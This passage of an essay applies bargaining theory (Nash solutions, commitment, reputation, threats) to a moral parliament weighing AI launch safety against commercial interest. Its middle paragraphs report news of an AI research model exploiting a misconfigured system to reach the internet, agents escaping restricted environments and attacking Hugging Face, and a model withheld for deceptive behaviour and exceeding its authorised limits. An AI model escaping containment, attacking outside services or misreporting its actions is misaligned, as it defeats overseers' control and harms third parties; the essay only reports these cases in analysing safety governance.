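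This reason complicates the no-launch default, which gives s = 1 only if the non-endangerment delegate thinks that not launching is completely safe. The delegate might instead think that a pause meets only 70% of its demand because it would help a more dangerous developer. Suppose a very careful launch would meet all of the demand and be as bad for the commercial delegate as no launch at all. Then a is 0.7 and b is 1, and the delegates settle at 0.76. If the duty not to endanger the public covers only the company's own conduct, and not dangers that other companies create, not launching still gives s = 1. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the danger depends on how developers build AI, including whether they are willing or required to hold a model back when something looks wrong, and so is not a fixed probability.

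OpenAI's default for training changed for 11 days. In September 2026 a research model took advantage of a misconfigured system to gain limited access to the internet, and the company responded by halting training of its strongest models. It then set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. Some escaped and reached the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It had already paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

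During such a pause, anyone who wants to resume training has to make the case for it. A non-endangerment delegate with a satiable demand could agree to resume once the company had met the delegate's limit. A delegate with an insatiable demand would have asked for more checks, and more were possible. METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but three weeks after training resumed they said they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

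OpenAI's release decisions look more like a no-launch default. In late September it cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't meet its safety standards, according to New York Times reporting relayed by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The model fell short in staying within its authorised limits and in telling users what it had done, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said the company sets an extremely high standard for models it releases to users. OpenAI gave no new release date.

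A model that has to pass a test before release stays unreleased while people argue about it. The Safety and Security Committee's right of approval, described earlier, also favors keeping it unreleased. The commercial cost was much smaller than that of cancelling a company's only product, since OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only a few weeks before and could still sell it.

A company can therefore have one default for training, which continues until someone stops it, and another for release, which waits until someone approves it. With the same credence of 0.2, the non-endangerment delegate would get nothing at the training stage and everything at the release stage under the Nash formula. The difference matters because OpenAI's agents got out in both July and September before the company had decided to release anything, so a strict default for releases offered no protection.

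## Whether refusing to compromise makes a delegate strong or weak

A delegate can be uncompromising in what it wants or in how it negotiates. A lexical delegate ranks safety above everything else, but that ranking alone doesn't make it a tough negotiator, because it accepts any deal that adds even a little safety. A committed delegate has made a demand and will reject anything less, whatever its priorities are.

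### Caring more and settling for less

In the running case, with w at 0.6, the non-endangerment delegate expects a safety level of 0.2 without a deal, and the commercial delegate would agree to any level up to 0.5. Suppose the commercial delegate makes one final offer of a safety level of 0.201 in return for every low-stakes issue. The non-endangerment delegate accepts, because its lexical ranking puts any gain in safety above all the low-stakes issues. The commercial delegate's utility rises from 0.80 to about 0.92 in exchange for raising the safety level by only 0.001.

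A delegate that places only 80% of its value on safety would reject this offer because it needs a safety level of at least 0.25. It therefore demands more safety than the delegate that cares more about safety.

The same thing happens under the Nash formula if the delegates are opposed on the low-stakes issues and the disagreement point is the lottery held without a deal. They then settle on a level one fifth of the way from the lowest the safety delegate would accept to 0.5.

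| Share of the delegate's value on safety | Lowest safety level it would accept | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (lexical) | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The lexical delegate gets the least safety because it loses nothing it ranks first when it concedes the low-stakes issues, so the other side doesn't have to compensate it. It is firm only in refusing to go below 0.2, and every delegate has some level below which it would rather have no deal.

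A satiable duty is closer to a fixed demand. If the delegate wants s to reach 0.4 and sees no value in partial progress, it will reject a plan with s = 0.3. But if it accepts lotteries, it prefers a 21% chance of reaching 0.4 to the 20% chance it expects without a deal, so the commercial delegate can still win its votes by offering a slightly better chance.

### How commitment creates power

Schelling (1980), in an essay first published in 1956, explains how people gain bargaining power by giving up their freedom to concede. In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him. If the seller knows about the bet and would rather sell at $16,000 than not at all, she has to accept $16,000.

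The buyer values the house as much as before. He wins because he has changed what backing down would cost him, and the seller can see this. An agent with fixed instructions has the same advantage. If a board authorises its agent to pay up to $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, nobody can talk the agent into paying more.

If only one of our two delegates could bind itself like this, it would take nearly all the gain from trade. The non-endangerment delegate could demand 0.49, and the commercial delegate would accept because its utility would be 0.804 instead of the 0.80 it expects without a deal. If only the commercial delegate could commit, it could insist on 0.201. The board's credences help to set the two ends of this range, and the end the delegates reach depends on which of them can commit.

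Commitment can also fail. If a delegate binds itself to a demand of 0.6, which is more than the other side would ever give, there is no deal. There is also no deal if both delegates bind themselves to incompatible demands. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter, each of whom may sign a final offer before receiving the other's.

Deadlock is worse for the non-endangerment delegate than it realises, because the lottery it expects is never held and the company launches with s at 0.

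### Why both sides might take the risk

Rational negotiators might not avoid deadlock, even when it is very bad for them. *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) gave the first formal account of why. Its crucial assumption is that people don't know, when they make a demand, how hard it will be to back down.

*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) studies a close variant in which two players divide a surplus of size 1. They announce their demands at the same time, and if the demands add up to more than 1, each player either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer. If both stick, both get nothing. The penalty for backing down is either zero or larger than the whole surplus. Each player independently faces the large penalty with probability q, and a player that faces it always sticks.

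The incentive to demand too much is clearest in the version where both costs become public before the players decide whether to stick to their demands. Suppose q is 0.3 and both players plan to ask for half. If one asks for 0.9 instead, there is a 21% chance that it alone faces the high cost, in which case the other player gives way and it gets 0.9. There is a 9% chance that both face the high cost and it gets nothing. In the remaining 70% of cases, it can back down without penalty and get at least 0.5. Its expected share is therefore at least about 0.54, more than the 0.5 it would get by asking for half.

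The other player faces the same temptation. Dutta shows that for any q, some equilibrium carries a risk of deadlock, and that when q is below a half, every equilibrium does. If the costs stay private, as in Crawford's model, the players can deadlock with probability q².

These results depend on the cost being either zero or enormous. In another version, the cost can also take any value in between, both players face the same cost, and each learns it with a very small error. Deadlock then never occurs in equilibrium. If one player makes a large demand, the other gains little by giving way and is more likely to stick to its own demand, so each player would rather be the one with the smaller demand.

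It is unclear what a delegate in a moral parliament would lose by backing down. A union leader who backs down may lose an election, but an imaginary delegate has no career to protect. A theorist who wants delegates to be able to commit to a position has to write that ability into the rules, and nothing in a moral view determines which delegate should have it.

Rethink Priorities mentions penalising deadlock as a way to make bargaining more like voting. With a lexical delegate, the effect depends on what the penalty is. If failing to agree leaves both delegates with worse outcomes on prices and markets, only the commercial delegate has a strong reason to settle. If it reduces safety, the non-endangerment delegate will accept any terms that leave it with more safety than failing to agree would.

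### A reputation for stubbornness

A negotiator may not need a binding commitment if others think it might be stubborn by nature. Abreu and Gul (2000) assume in *Bargaining and Reputation* that each player has some chance of being an obstinate type, who always demands a fixed share and rejects anything less. Ordinary players can imitate this type, so each side waits for the other to give in, and the delay leaves both worse off.

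Let the players demand shares α₁ and α₂, which add up to more than 1. Player 2 can concede now and get 1 − α₁. If it waits, it loses value at its rate of impatience, r₂, but if player 1 concedes in the meantime, it gains an extra α₁ + α₂ − 1. These two effects balance, so that player 2 is indifferent between waiting and conceding, if player 1 concedes at the rate

λ₁ = r₂(1 − α₁)/(α₁ + α₂ − 1).

Because only ordinary players ever concede, a player looks more likely to be obstinate the longer they hold out. If z₁ is the initial chance that player 1 is obstinate, player 2 becomes certain that player 1 is obstinate after a time of −ln(z₁)/λ₁. The same formula applies with the players reversed. In equilibrium both players must become certain at the same moment, so the player who would take longer to convince the other has to concede at the start with some probability.

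Suppose our two delegates are dividing the range between s = 0.2 and s = 0.5, and each demands 60% of it. The non-endangerment delegate asks for 0.38 and the commercial delegate offers 0.32. Each loses 5% of the value of a deal for every week of delay, so each concedes at a rate of 10% a week. If the non-endangerment delegate has a 10% chance of being obstinate and the commercial delegate a 1% chance, then at that rate the first would have given in by about week 23 and the second by about week 46, unless they were obstinate. The commercial delegate therefore gives in immediately with probability 0.9, even though the non-endangerment delegate is probably bluffing.

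Abreu and Gul find that a player is stronger if it is more likely to be obstinate, if its rival is more impatient, and if it demands less. Impatience could matter a great deal at an AI company. If the launch has to wait while the delegates argue, delay costs the commercial delegate money and gives the non-endangerment delegate what it wants. This advantage depends on not launching being the default, so it disappears if the launch goes ahead during the argument.

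People do seem to imitate stubborn types. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer had laboratory subjects bargain under the rules of this model, and the subjects copied the stubborn types that the experimenters had introduced.

A lexical delegate is not an obstinate type, since it would take 0.201 if that were the best offer available. It also can't easily pretend to be one, because a reputation for stubbornness requires the commercial delegate to have some doubt about what the lexical delegate would accept. Rethink Priorities thinks a model of an individual's voting can assume that moral views have full information about one another. If the same holds for bargaining, the commercial delegate has no such doubt.

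### Threats against a lexical delegate

Lexical priorities are a serious weakness when the other side can make threats. Suppose that without a deal, the non-endangerment delegate expects a safety level of 0.2 and a fifth of what it wants on the low-stakes issues. The commercial delegate finds a way to lower the expected safety level by 0.01, and threatens to do so unless the non-endangerment delegate gives up all its low-stakes votes.

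A delegate with 80% of its value on safety would lose 0.008 if the commercial delegate carried out the threat. Its position on the low-stakes issues is worth 0.04 to it, so it would give up at most a fifth of that position to avoid the loss. The lexical delegate would give up its whole position on those issues, which would raise the commercial delegate's utility from 0.80 to 0.92 and leave the safety level at 0.2. An ordinary trade halfway along the range would have raised safety to 0.35 in return for the same votes.

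The lexical delegate would resist the threat if it thought it could still sell those votes, because selling them could bring it up to 0.3 of extra safety, while the threat concerns only 0.01. The threat succeeds if the commercial delegate has committed itself to buying nothing, so a lexical delegate is most vulnerable to an opponent that has made such a commitment.

Larger threats can reduce safety itself. Suppose the commercial delegate can propose something more dangerous than an immediate launch, such as giving the system away with no safeguards, which we score as s = −0.5. This plan is also worse for business, so the commercial delegate values it at 0.9, compared with 1 for an immediate launch on its own terms. The delegate announces that it will cast its 80 ballots for this plan if the talks fail.

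The threat lowers the expected safety level without a deal from 0.2 to −0.2 (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.5)), but it lowers the commercial delegate's expected utility only from 0.80 to 0.72. With these figures, the Nash formula gives a safety level of −0.02, so in practice the delegates agree on an immediate launch (s = 0). Without the threat, they would have agreed on s = 0.26.

This larger threat would work against any delegate that cares mainly about safety, but only the lexical delegate will give up any amount of other goods to avoid even a tiny loss of safety. If the commercial delegate can repeat a small threat, it can get its way on prices one month and on the choice of markets the next.

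A policy of never giving in to threats would protect the non-endangerment delegate. Carrying out these threats hurts the commercial delegate, so it has no reason to make one that it knows will fail. But the non-endangerment delegate would need to be committed to this policy as well as having lexical priorities, because whenever it refused and the commercial delegate carried out its threat, it would end up with less safety than if it had given in.

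### Should the rules forbid threats?

Bostrom wanted to rule out blackmail but did not fully define it. One workable rule is that if the talks fail, each delegate must vote as it would have if nobody could bargain. The commercial delegate could then vote for an immediate launch, which it wants, but not for giving the system away. Moral Marketplace Theory includes a similar rule.

A good reason to adopt such a rule is that the parliament is supposed to help one agent act on several moral views the agent finds credible. If the commercial delegate carries out its threat, the company may give the system away, which is worse than an immediate launch according to both views. If the threat succeeds, the outcome moves towards the view whose delegate is better at making threats, regardless of how likely that view is to be correct.

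But the rule also takes a bargaining threat away from the non-endangerment delegate. If that delegate is indifferent about prices and markets, it loses nothing by threatening to oppose the commercial delegate on all of them. With w at 0.6 and a random dictator as the disagreement point, such a threat raises the safety level from 0.20 to 0.26. The rule forbids it because the delegate has no other reason to vote against the commercial delegate's prices.

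In this example, the uncompromising delegate is still better off with the rule against threats. The safety level is 0.20 when neither side may threaten, but the commercial delegate's dangerous plan brings it down to 0 when both may. If no such plan existed, the uncompromising delegate would be better off without the rule.

The rule does not prevent hard bargaining. The commercial delegate can still offer 0.201 and refuse to go higher, because its only threat is to vote for what it wants. To prevent this, the theorist needs a rule for dividing the gains, such as the Nash formula.

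### Could a balancing delegate pose as lexical?

If uncompromising delegates did better in a moral parliament, every delegate would have a reason to appear uncompromising. Under the Nash formula with a lottery as the disagreement point, doing so would leave a delegate worse off. A delegate with 80% of its value on safety gets a safety level of 0.30, but would get only 0.26 if it convinced everyone that it was lexical. Both it and the lexical delegate would get more safety by exaggerating their interest in prices.

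Under other rules, a delegate gains a great deal by pretending that its duty is absolute. This happens if the company gives a veto to any view that treats its duty as absolute, or if it maximises expected choiceworthiness without rescaling the views, which gives a lexical delegate unlimited weight.

MacAskill pointed out, however, that a moral view's ranking of the options cannot be concealed. He was discussing tactical voting, but the point applies equally to bargaining. Newberry and Ord note that most voting systems give voters a reason to misrepresent their preferences. They suggest instead that a theorist could stipulate this problem away, just as they stipulate that the delegates don't know how the parliament really decides.

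MacAskill is right about theories, but a board learns about them from people, who can exaggerate. A director who favours caution might describe her view as absolute because she expects her colleagues to haggle over anything less. Or she might be sincere but mistaken, since someone who has never faced a serious conflict between safety and other goods may not know whether she would accept a trade.

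### How people respond to offers

In two of the five studies in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000), people responded with moral outrage to trade-offs that put a price on values that people call sacred. They also responded with "cleansing", or efforts to reaffirm their own moral commitments. But *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) points out that people often go along with such trade-offs when someone presents them as routine or tragic. Some people who call a value absolute may therefore be balancing it against other things.

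In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues doubted that experiments giving unrealistic scenarios to North American students could settle the matter. They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals. They classed participants as moral absolutists if they would accept no trade on the disputed issue, however great the benefit to their people. This was true of 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about 80% of the refugees.

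The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three kinds of deal. In one experiment with settlers, the basic deal was that Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank in return for peace. The second version added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. The third left out the money, but the Palestinians would also give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them.

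Adding money or another material benefit to the compromise made the absolutists angrier and increased their support for violent opposition. It had the opposite effect on participants who opposed the compromise but were not absolutists. Symbolic concessions by the other side reduced the absolutists' hostility, cutting the odds of intense anger and disgust among students by about half and the odds of strong support for violence among settlers by three-quarters. But these concessions did not seem to make participants more confident that the deal would succeed.

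These absolutists preferred a deal without extra money to the same deal with it. A lexical delegate, by contrast, would consider the deal with money at least as good, because the money doesn't affect its first priority and can only help with the rest. Ginges and colleagues suggest that the absolutists were following a moral rule against measuring sacred values on the same scale as material goods. A delegate whose view included that rule would object to some bargains because of what the other side had offered, even if those bargains left safety unchanged.

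The experiments don't show whether such people bargain well or badly. The deals were hypothetical, and the researchers measured emotions and support for violence, not how much each side got. The experiments also tested offers to give up something sacred, whereas the non-endangerment delegate trades low-stakes votes for more safety, which even someone who would never give up safety might gladly do.

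Giving an imaginary delegate the absolutists' anger would also be a mistake, because an insulting offer can't offend a moral view, although a view may imply that certain offers are wrong. An apology would sway the non-endangerment delegate only if it made the public safer or satisfied one of the delegate's second-tier preferences.

The findings are more relevant to the directors who have to negotiate for these views. *Reframing Sacred Values* draws on random samples of people in the same conflict and interviews with their leaders, and suggests that reframing a dispute can stop sacred values from blocking an agreement. If directors resemble the people in these surveys, an executive who offers cautious colleagues a larger research budget in return for an earlier launch may make them less willing to agree. Acknowledging that the company has a duty to the public might work better, even though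 a lexical delegate would give the acknowledgement no weight.
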